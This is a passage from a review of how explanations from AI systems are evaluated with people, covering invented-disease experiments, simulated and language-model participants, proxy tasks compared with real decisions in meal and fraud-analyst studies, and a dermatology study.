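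An explanation might also change what people learn. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, incorrect explanations misled participants even though the AI's advice was correct. The usual measures of overreliance would miss this because they count only cases where the advice is wrong. Vicente and Matute's second phase, in which participants work without the AI, would be a good way to test whether people who had read incorrect explanations for correct advice go on to make mistakes of their own.

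There is reason to expect only modest benefits from explanations. Johnson cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as do Vicente and Matute, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But an average over many tasks can hide the fact that explanations help in some settings and hurt in others, and researchers can use invented diseases to create both kinds of setting.

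### Is diagnosing Blockies application-grounded?

Johnson calls the framework application-grounded for practical reasons. Results from practitioners may apply only to one specialty, while the tasks researchers give lay people, such as solving a maze, often have little in common with a medical decision. The Blockies are meant to avoid both problems. Participants look for defined characteristics in an image, as clinicians do in some standardized diagnostic methods. They receive advice from a trained model that makes its own mistakes, and the story and the bonus give them a reason to care about the answer.

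These are improvements on a maze, but they make the task resemble a diagnosis only in structure. The participants and the disease are both still substitutes, so there are no practitioners whose behavior can be compared with that of the lay participants.

This weakens the finding about stakes most. A doctor risks harming a patient, damaging her reputation and possibly being sued, and her years of training might give her the confidence to overrule an AI when it matters. Johnson's high-stakes participants were given a story and the chance to receive £4.50. They may have relied on the AI because they were beginners, in which case higher stakes could have the opposite effect on a specialist.

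Vinas and colleagues invented the disease but recruited physicians, through Prolific, to treat 60 fictitious patients with Lindsay Syndrome, this time without images. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

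In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. In the second experiment, 118 physicians tested a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

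In the first experiment, the physicians chose to leave only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. Their ratings for that group were close to 70 in both experiments, about the same as the recovery rate among treated patients. They may have been reporting how often the drug seemed to work, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

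Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, and they conclude that physicians are no less inclined to follow a wrong classification. This gives reason to question the assumption that experts will catch an AI's errors. But the researchers gave the physicians no information about medical history, other illnesses or the course of the disease, so that prior knowledge could not affect the results. To judge the AI's label, the physicians had little more to go on than the recoveries they saw, as a layperson would have.

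## Simulated users as a first test of explanations

An experiment with people can compare only a few kinds of explanation at once. Swaroop and colleagues, for instance, used only one-line explanations. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) proposes trying explanations on a computer model of a user first, then testing only the promising ones on people. The method's name, XAIsim2real, comes from robotics, where engineers use simulations before they work with expensive machines. Nofshin and colleagues presented the method as a poster at a workshop on AI safety.

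### The six parts of XAIsim2real

1. A set of properties that an explanation can have, such as being short.
2. A task, which fixes what the user sees and which answer is correct.
3. A simulated user, which learns the task from examples.
4. An AI function, which turns an input into an output and which the explanation describes.
5. A method for producing explanations that have a chosen property.
6. A study with people, to check what the simulation found.

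Researchers can swap any part for another. In their own test, Nofshin and colleagues used feature attributions, which give each input a positive or negative weight. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives *x*ᵀ*w*, where *x* is the inputs and *w* is the weights. This sum serves as a prediction of the AI function's output, *f*(*x*).

They define three properties as losses, so lower values are better. In the formulas, I{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

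**Sparsity** counts the weights that are not zero:

sparsity loss = Σ I{*w*ᵢ ≠ 0}

**Faithfulness** measures how well the explanation reproduces the AI function's behavior for inputs *x*′ close to the original. E stands for the average over those inputs. The first formula is for an AI function that outputs a number, the second for one that outputs yes or no:

faithfulness loss = E(*f*(*x*′) − *x*′ᵀ*w*)²

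faithfulness loss = E I{*f*(*x*′) ≠ I{*x*′ᵀ*w* > 0}}

The second is simply the share of nearby inputs for which the explanation predicts the wrong output.

**Robustness** measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If *w*′ is the explanation for *x*′, then

robustness loss = the largest value of ‖*w* − *w*′‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ for any *x*′ within a distance *r* of *x*

An explanation that never changes is perfectly robust, even if its weights are wrong.

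For a simple enough AI function, one explanation can have all three properties, which leaves no competing explanations to compare. Nofshin and colleagues therefore wrote three functions that they knew would force a trade-off between the properties. In the first, a single measurement decides each case, but which measurement it is varies from case to case. The second has a steady long-term trend with rapid wiggles on top. The third depends on many measurements at once, in ways that differ sharply between regions of inputs.

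For each function, the researchers made four kinds of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. The last three were meant to be as faithful as the required properties allowed. Taken literally, the formula for this requires a sparsity loss of zero, which would leave an explanation with no weights, but the sparse explanations in the study kept two weights.

### A user with a limited budget

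The simulated user is a small decision tree, a program that sorts each case with at most two yes-or-no questions about the numbers it receives. It learns the questions from ten examples with correct answers. Nofshin and colleagues limited it to two questions because they doubted that people would grasp a deeper tree in one session. They also rounded its inputs to one significant figure, since people tend to shorten long numbers.

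One version of this user has what they call a limited cognitive budget. An alien from their later study with people shows how the limit works:

| Measurement | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 90 | −0.13 | −11.7 |
| Glow | 40 | −1 | −40 |
| Antenna length | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Hearing | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The products add up to 10.3, and a total above zero means the alien is healthy. A user with a limited budget counts only the two features with the largest weights in absolute value. These are glow and antenna length, whose products add up to −28, so this user would lean towards calling the alien sick. A sparse explanation for the same alien would list only glow and hearing. Their products add up to 10, so both users would correctly call the alien healthy.

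The example also shows that the advantage of sparse explanations for the limited user comes partly from how the study materials were made. For this AI function, the sparse explanations were already faithful, so Nofshin and colleagues had to make a separate faithful explanation that was not sparse, by adding 0.6 to some weights that were really zero and subtracting it from others. The 0.6 for antenna length appears to be one of these additions. Because it is larger than the 0.5 for hearing, the limited user counts the added weight and leaves out the weight for hearing, which matters.

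### Three questions about aliens

The people in the study also received an invented medical story, in which they cared for aliens with measurements such as glow, antenna length and tentacle reflex. The diseases had no names, and each alien was either healthy or sick. Like Narayanan and colleagues, Nofshin and colleagues chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

They also removed every mention of AI and told participants that the weights came from an "alien researcher". Participants did not think they were using an AI's explanation, so differences in their trust in AI did not affect the results.

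There were three tasks:

- **Forward simulation.** Is this alien healthy or sick? The correct answer is the AI function's output, *f*(*x*).
- **Counterfactual simulation.** One measurement has changed by an amount Δ. Will the alien's risk score go up or down? The correct answer is "up" if *f*(*x* + Δ) ≥ *f*(*x*).
- **Forbidden feature.** A new law bans doctors from using glow in a diagnosis. Did this doctor use it? The correct answer is "yes" if leaving out glow would change *f*(*x*). (The printed formula has an equals sign where it needs a "not equal" sign, so it gives the opposite answer.)

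As in Lage and colleagues' experiments, the AI function defines the correct answer in all three, so participants could not catch it making a mistake.

### What the simulation predicted and what people did

Nofshin and colleagues ran 18 simulations, one for each combination of task, AI function and budget. Ten showed clear differences between explanations, and the researchers chose four of these to test with people. Those four simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations.

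Of the 287 people recruited through Prolific, 156 passed the comprehension checks. These 156 were split into 16 groups of 7 to 13 people (median 10), one for each kind of explanation in each of the four tests. Participants studied ten aliens with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then answered 30 questions. Everyone had some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether any kind was better than no explanation.

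The table compares the explanation that did best in simulation with the significant differences among people. The last column covers the people who scored in the top half of their group.

| Task | Best in simulation | All participants | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others | Faithful beat all three others |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not the other two | Robust beat all three others |
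| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Faithful beat both robust kinds; sparse beat neither |
| Forward simulation with timers | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

Nofshin and colleagues report *p*-values but no numerical effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much any property helped. For the forbidden feature, all three *p*-values were below 0.01.

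That result is also the easiest to understand. A faithful explanation gives the true weight for glow, and a participant only has to check whether it is zero. In this task's AI function, glow often had a small weight, such as 0.05. A sparse explanation keeps only the two largest weights, so it would show glow as zero even though the doctor had used it.

The counterfactual result needs more care. The AI function was the one with wiggles on a trend, roughly

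*f*(*x*) = Σ (5 sin 20*x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ is the long-term effect of a measurement. In one of the questions, core temperature falls by 15 and its long-term effect is 20, so the trend lowers the risk score by 300. The wiggle can change the score by 10 at most. The risk score must therefore go down.

The robust explanation listed the long-term effects, so it pointed to the right answer. The "faithful" explanation described the slope at the alien's present temperature, which could be anything from about −80 to 120 depending on where in a wiggle the alien was, so it could easily have the wrong sign. But Nofshin and colleagues had measured faithfulness only for very small changes, and the question was about a large one. For a change that large, the robust explanation was more faithful. The result shows that an explanation should be accurate at the scale of the question, not that people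 benefit from stability itself.

### Did the simulation predict the human results?

Of the 17 predicted differences, 7 held among all participants and 13 among the top half. Nofshin and colleagues found no case in which people did better with the explanation the simulation ranked lower. They conclude that the simulation matched high-performing users and that its strong patterns also appeared in people.

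The figure of 13 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose the top half by the same scores they then compared, which left about five people in each group. Dropping the lower scores makes the people in a group look more alike than they were, so chance differences pass a significance test more often than the *p*-values imply. The researchers had good reason to separate the participants, since in one task some scored nearly 30 out of 30 and others about 15, which is what guessing would give. But the researchers could have sorted people by the strategies they wrote down before the test, much as Swaroop and colleagues sorted theirs by earlier answers.

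The choice of conditions matters more because a screening test can wrongly reject an explanation that would have helped people. Nofshin and colleagues say that the simulation missed no effects that they saw in people, but they tested people only in conditions where the simulation had already found differences. To learn how often the simulation misses an effect, they would have to test people in some of the eight conditions where it found no differences.

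They also used the simulated user's performance to pick the 30 questions for each task. With the best explanation, the simulated user answered ten of them correctly and ten incorrectly, and its performance on the other ten did not depend on the explanation. This mixture gave people a chance to contradict the simulation. But the questions are not a sample of ordinary cases, so even exact scores would not show how much an explanation helps in general.

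People and the simulated user can also reach the same ranking in different ways. In the counterfactual task, some participants with robust explanations did well without using them. They worked out patterns from the ten practice aliens instead, such as that a rising pulse lowers the risk score. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore, which frees people's attention for the cases. This reason would not apply to the simulated user, because it was a decision tree and limited attention does not affect it.

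In forward simulation, the tree also received the weighted total as an input, whereas people had to think of calculating it. Of the 156 participants, about half had this task, and only 15 described doing so. This probably explains much of the gap between the top half and the rest. The simulation mostly tests whether an explanation contains the information a task requires, in a form that a simple rule can use. It doesn't test whether people will find the rule. It is still useful to run before paying participants, because an explanation without the information is unlikely to help anyone.

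These experiments did not test clinical decisions. Simulated and human users answered the same artificial questions about the same handwritten functions, and the task involved no medical knowledge and no risk of being misled by a wrong diagnosis. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that a future version could represent prior knowledge by giving the simulated user starting beliefs. Researchers would still have to find out what clinicians believe, and forward simulation can be a poor guide to people's decisions even in studies with human participants.

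### Language models as participants

Unlike a decision tree, which has to be trained for each task, a language model can read the instructions meant for people. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models an experiment that Celar and Byrne had run with people. The experiment compared causal explanations ("the output was this because…") with counterfactual ones ("the output would have changed if…") in a familiar setting (the legal alcohol limit for drivers) and an unfamiliar one (the safety of a chemical). The best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They did well at predicting the AI's output and worst at reproducing how confident people felt.

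In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a broader check with 14 models and adaptations of five studies. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used a system called EXMOS to improve an AI model by editing its training data. Each participant saw information about the data, information about the model, or both. The model's accuracy improved most for those who saw both and least for those who saw only information about the model.

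Each language model had five attempts at the same job, and Kenny and colleagues repeated this 100 times per display. They compared the order of the three displays with the professionals' order using Spearman's rank correlation. For three items without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 4

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Six models gave the same order as the professionals (ρ = 1). Six had one neighboring pair the wrong way round (0.5), and two were closer to the reverse order (−0.5).

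Kenny and colleagues describe 12 of the 14 models as trending positively, but half of all possible orders score as positive on this measure. A model that swaps the best display with the second best still scores 0.5, although a researcher who trusted it would pick the wrong display. Only five models had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, and those intervals don't account for uncertainty in the professionals' order. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, matched the professionals' order exactly, while Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.5.

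Averaged over all five studies and all models, the correlation was 0.65. Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the model's errors for two explanations, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the average human scores. The order is certain to survive if

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*m*₁ − *m*₂|

In another of the five studies, people who learned from counterfactual explanations were 63.6% accurate and those who learned from causal ones 61.4%. A model that scored 20 points too high with both would still rank them correctly, but one that scored 18 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 21 with causal ones would reverse the order. More runs of the same model would not fix this, because they only measure its own averages more precisely. Simulated participants are therefore least dependable when two explanations lead to similar accuracy,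 which is also when a study with people needs the largest sample.

Language models also have prior knowledge. The people in that study learned about blood alcohol, but Kenny and colleagues worried that the models had seen the standard formula in training. They gave the models invented data instead, with features named X1 and X2, much as Nofshin and colleagues had used alien prescriptions in place of real medicine. The models could no longer recall the answer, but they were also no longer doing the same task as the people. In another test, which involved sorting short biographies by profession, the models did so well unaided that advice could barely improve their performance, and Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results. The same could happen with alien prescriptions. A model that can easily work through eight rules has little reason to rely on bad advice, so it would be a poor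 stand-in for a tired crowdworker.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues think simulating users is most promising for studies that need clinicians, who are hard to recruit. But they say the approach can't measure experts' real trust and would struggle with domains entirely outside a model's training data. An invented disease is such a domain by design, at least until the study is published and future models train on it.

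In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) object to replacing human participants with language models at all. They found that when a small change of wording greatly altered a question's meaning, the models' answers diverged from people's, even for a model trained on data from psychology experiments. They recommend checking a model against people for every new application, which would remove much of the saving. Kenny and colleagues also present their method as an addition to user studies rather than a replacement.

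Language models may be more useful for finding faults in the questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how to run a planned experiment on language models and read their reasoning to check whether they interpret each question as the researcher intended. In the XAIsim2real study, four people misused the weights by checking whether the aliens' measurements matched them. Such a pilot might have caught that misunderstanding before anyone was paid to take part.

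## Experiments that compare proxy tasks with real decisions

Researchers who use a proxy task assume that an explanation that does well on it will also do well on the real decision. Testing this requires running both, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did using photographs of meals in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Two other experiments, with professional fraud analysts, show how much a result can change even when the people and the task are real. None of these experiments used an invented disease, so how far their results apply to invented diseases depends on what a proxy task changes.

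### Changing the question and changing the content

Suppose the real decision is whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A researcher can change the question and ask people to predict the AI's diagnosis. Or she can change the content and ask whether an invented patient, called a Blocky, has an invented disease, called Osteocuboid Degeneration. People diagnosing a Blocky still have to decide what is wrong with the patient and can ignore the AI, while people predicting the AI's diagnosis have to think about the AI to answer the question.

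Swaroop and colleagues, Johnson, and Vicente and Matute changed the content but still asked participants to make a decision. Nofshin and colleagues changed both the content and the question. Lage and colleagues did too, because the system itself defined the right answers to their questions about aliens. Buçinca and colleagues cite the Lage study as an example of a proxy task. In their own experiments they changed the question but kept the content, so their results are most relevant to studies like those of Lage and Nofshin.

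### Predicting an AI and judging a meal

Participants in the two online experiments saw 24 photographs of plates of food. The underlying decision was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because most people know something about it and might want an AI's help. They simulated the AI and made it wrong about six of the 24 plates.

They also created two types of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar, leaving people to work out what the plates had in common. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Either type could expose a mistake. When the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, the list of ingredients didn't match the photograph. When it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the similar plates showed the wrong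 food.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from the explanation. They also saw the plate's true fat content, so that the task would measure their understanding of the AI and not their knowledge of nutrition. In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations got one type for half the plates and the other type for the rest.

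| | Proxy task: similar plates | Proxy task: ingredients | Actual task: similar plates | Actual task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates, but in the actual task they favored the one that listed ingredients on both measures, so the proxy results did not predict which explanation people would like.

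The proxy task also did not show a difference in performance that appeared in the actual task. People predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either type of explanation. In the actual task, when the AI was wrong, they were right more often with similar plates than with ingredients (*p* = 0.01). The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong in these cases had given the same answer as the AI. Overreliance was therefore 37% with similar plates and 52% with ingredients.

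The subjective ratings were misleading even within the actual task. Most people said the AI whose explanations listed ingredients was more helpful, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. In the proxy task, people's preferences were reversed, and their performance did not differ between explanations as it did in the actual task. A researcher who chose the explanation people preferred in the proxy task would have picked the one that was better at exposing errors, but probably by luck.

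The difference in catching errors hardly affected overall accuracy. People were right about 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredients when the AI was right, which it was for three-quarters of the plates:

similar plates: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74

ingredients: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

Explanations of either type seemed to help a little. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation (*p* = 0.02). But the degrees of freedom in that test match the number of answers (2,016), not the number of people (84). Answers from the same person tend to be alike, and only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The comparisons between the two types of explanation don't have this problem. No group was more accurate than the AI,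 which was right 75% of the time.

### Why the question might matter

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because of attention. People can't predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, so they prefer the explanation that is easier to study. In the proxy task, 61% said the AI with ingredients required more thinking. People judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and they may do this more often when the explanation looks demanding. They might also take a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent AI. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask about mental demand in the actual task.

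They also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the actual task. Eight preferred similar plates and nine said they trusted them more, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that having to explain their reasoning made people pay more attention to the explanations. However, these participants were mostly graduate students, who may have had different preferences from online workers. Their performance also did not clearly fit the idea that they paid more attention. Many said that similar plates made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when shown similar plates.

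In the proxy task, when the AI was wrong, people predicted its answer only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Many of them probably gave the true answer instead, since the screen showed the plate's fat content. A version without that information might have been better at showing differences between the explanations, so the result doesn't rule out every task in which people predict an AI's answer.

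### How real was the actual task?

The actual task was also artificial. Mechanical Turk workers earned $5 for about ten minutes, and nobody was going to eat the food. Buçinca and colleagues count the task as application-grounded because the intended users of a nutrition system need not be experts. That reasonably supports their choice of participants, but people choosing lunch don't usually ask whether fat exceeds a certain percentage of the nutrients. Participants without the AI were right only 46% of the time, no better than chance.

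The experiments compared two artificial tasks with the same content. They show that changing the question can change which explanation looks better, but they included only two explanations, so they can't show how often this happens. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and report the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance.

If attention explains the mismatch between proxy tasks and real decisions, an invented disease should cause fewer problems as long as participants still make a decision. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study could accept a drug without checking the explanation, just as people judging a meal could. But the subject of the task may also affect attention. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) argues that people with no stake in a task put in less effort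 than the people who would really use the system. An invented disease could also make participants pay more attention, since they can't recognize it from experience.

To find out, a researcher would have to keep the question, the participants and the AI's error rate the same and change only the disease. Neither the meal experiments nor the experiments with fraud analysts did this.

### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

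Even a study with real experts can fail to isolate the effect of an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lundberg and colleagues (2018), who tested a system that warns anesthesiologists when a patient's oxygen may fall too low. Five anesthesiologists did better with the system than without it, but they always saw its advice and explanation together, as in the alien prescription task.

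Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, avoided this problem. They worked with a system that scores an online retailer's purchases for fraud risk. It automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and human analysts review the rest. Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases in three stages. They saw only the purchase details in the first stage, the details and the model's score in the second, and an explanation as well in the third. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to one of three common methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

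Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new purchases. Jesus was an author of both papers. They made several changes to bring the experiment closer to the analysts' real work:

- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, the actual rate among those that analysts review, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could refer a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or reject it.
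- The researchers measured lost revenue as well as accuracy.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and the other with irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
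| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

### Accuracy and money

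Lost revenue depends on the price of each purchase and the kind of mistake. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose after consulting the analysts, it is

share lost = (0.8 × price of legitimate purchases rejected + 3 × price of frauds approved) / (4 × price of all legitimate purchases)

A legitimate purchase counts as four times its price because a satisfied customer will probably return. Rejecting a legitimate $100 purchase therefore costs $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. (In the printed formula, approved frauds have the wrong sign, so they would reduce the loss.)

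An analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, which is better than any condition in the table. But if all the purchases had the same price, she would lose about 13% of the revenue:

(0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 0.13

This is worse than any condition in the table. Accuracy alone would make the least careful analyst look like the best one.

### Which conclusion changed?

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that none of the three explanation methods significantly improved accuracy or reduced lost revenue compared with the score alone. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per purchase, respectively.

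They call this a drastically different conclusion from that of the earlier study, which they say attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant. So neither experiment found that adding an explanation to the score significantly improved accuracy.

The effect of the score itself reversed more clearly. When analysts saw the score, their accuracy fell from 62% to 51% in the first experiment but rose from 77% to 82% in the second. Explanations had looked useful in the first experiment partly because the score had reduced accuracy so much, and in the second there was no loss for them to recover.

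The different proportion of fraud does not account for this arithmetically. If we apply the second experiment's rates of detecting fraud and rejecting legitimate purchases to an equal mix of the two, accuracy would be about 65% with the purchase details, 69% with the score, and 64% or 65% with the explanations, so the score would still have helped. In a longer 2022 version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may do worse when half of the purchases are fraudulent. That could lower accuracy in every condition, but it doesn't explain why the score made it worse. By the second experiment, the analysts also had more experience and a new option for difficult cases. Since all of this changed together, we can't tell which change mattered, and chance may have contributed.

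Most of the time saved by the score depends on the researchers' assumption that each purchase an analyst referred to a senior colleague took ten extra minutes. The score reduced referrals from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase on average.

As with the meals, people's ratings did not match their performance. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, but the explanations did not improve their decisions. They were less confident with fake explanations and rated the information as worse, but their performance did not drop.

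### What three analysts can show

The second experiment doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, because it could easily have missed an effect that matters to the retailer. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and approving a fraud is the most expensive mistake. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight purchases that was not significant.

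Another limitation is that every analyst saw the purchase details first, then the score, then the explanations, with the fake ones last, so the effects of practice cannot be separated from the effects of the information. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give different people different conditions. These were all the analysts available for this system, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) notes that several other evaluations had only two or three experts. The experiment also gave the analysts no feedback on their performance, which they said they get in their real job.

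The comparison is still relevant to invented diseases, because researchers who invent a disease also decide how common it is, what people can do about it and how each mistake is penalized. Half of Vicente and Matute's main tissue samples were positive, though many real diseases are much rarer among the people tested. Swaroop and colleagues gave no points for any wrong medicine, however harmful it might have been, and participants could not refer a difficult alien to a specialist. These choices are easier to fix than participants' lack of medical knowledge. A researcher could make Lindsay Syndrome rare, add a button for a second opinion and deduct more points for a missed case than for a false alarm.

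### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Explainability in Focus*, a 2025 seminar report edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, Nava Tintarev says there are few replication studies of AI explanations. Researchers also seldom test the people who would use the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed used lay people or crowdworkers, and warned that fictitious tasks may not represent real situations.

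The more encouraging results don't fully answer whether proxy tasks can stand in for real decisions. Nofshin and colleagues built a simulated user to stand in for people, not for a real decision. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) also replaced the people rather than the task, and found that language models were not good enough to replace human participants.

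*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* makes a more modest case for forward simulation, treating it as a minimum requirement. It accepts that being able to predict an AI's answers may not lead to better decisions with the AI. But it argues that an explanation is unlikely to help people in practice if it can't help them predict the AI in a controlled setting where they have no other knowledge to use. On this view, a proxy task is useful for ruling out bad explanations, even if it can't identify the best one.

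Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt even this, since people at work rarely have to predict an AI's answer and may not need to be able to. The meal experiments partly support their objection. When the explanation showed similar plates, people did badly at predicting the AI's mistakes, but others doing the actual task caught 63% of them. The second group could see the AI's recommendation, so they only had to notice that something was wrong with it. A researcher who rejected similar plates because people couldn't predict the AI's errors would have rejected the better explanation. The objection is not decisive, because people predicted the AI's answers better than chance overall, and the true fat content on the screen may have distracted them.

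To be useful, a proxy task would probably have to detect small differences. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. In the comparison of AI advice with and without explanations, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so a large benefit on a proxy task is a reason to check the study's design before expecting the same benefit in practice.

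## How medical knowledge changes the effect of an explanation

The fraud experiments tested only professionals, and the meal experiments only people without special training, so neither shows how knowing the subject changes an explanation's effect. Studies of an invented disease can't show this either, because nobody knows the disease beforehand. If Chen, Feng and colleagues are right that people catch an AI's errors by using what they know about the task, explanations should help clinicians catch errors more than they help lay people. Experiments with real diseases only partly support this prediction.

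### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested lay people and physicians on photographs of skin disease in their 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) or nevi (ordinary moles). They first read a standard checklist for melanoma, which covers features such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and tried two practice questions. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups saw the diagnosis with either a heatmap of the regions that influenced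 it, similar photographs, or a short written explanation.

On average, people were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Shown with the diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
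| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations came out ahead overall because the AI was usually right:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

If the gains and losses stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the plain diagnosis when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time, although people might react differently to an AI that erred so often. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035), but their advantage over the plain diagnosis across all photographs was not (*p* = 0.10).

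The loss of 21 points and the gain of 13 don't show that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, because someone who is right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points from good advice but lose up to 70 from bad advice. If people's unaided accuracy was about the same on both kinds of photograph, correct advice with a written explanation fixed about 44% of their errors, and incorrect advice overturned about 30% of their right answers. On that assumption, even the group with the most persuasive explanations had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

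The AI improved accuracy mainly by stopping people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer. Accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but hardly changed on melanomas.

### Where the written explanations came from

One AI made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and asked it to give a lay person the reasons for that diagnosis. Each explanation is therefore a case for the diagnosis and contains no information about how the first AI reached it.

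In one example, the AI classified an atypical but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry was on the checklist that participants had just read, so they had little reason to object. A dermatologist would know that benign moles can be asymmetrical too.

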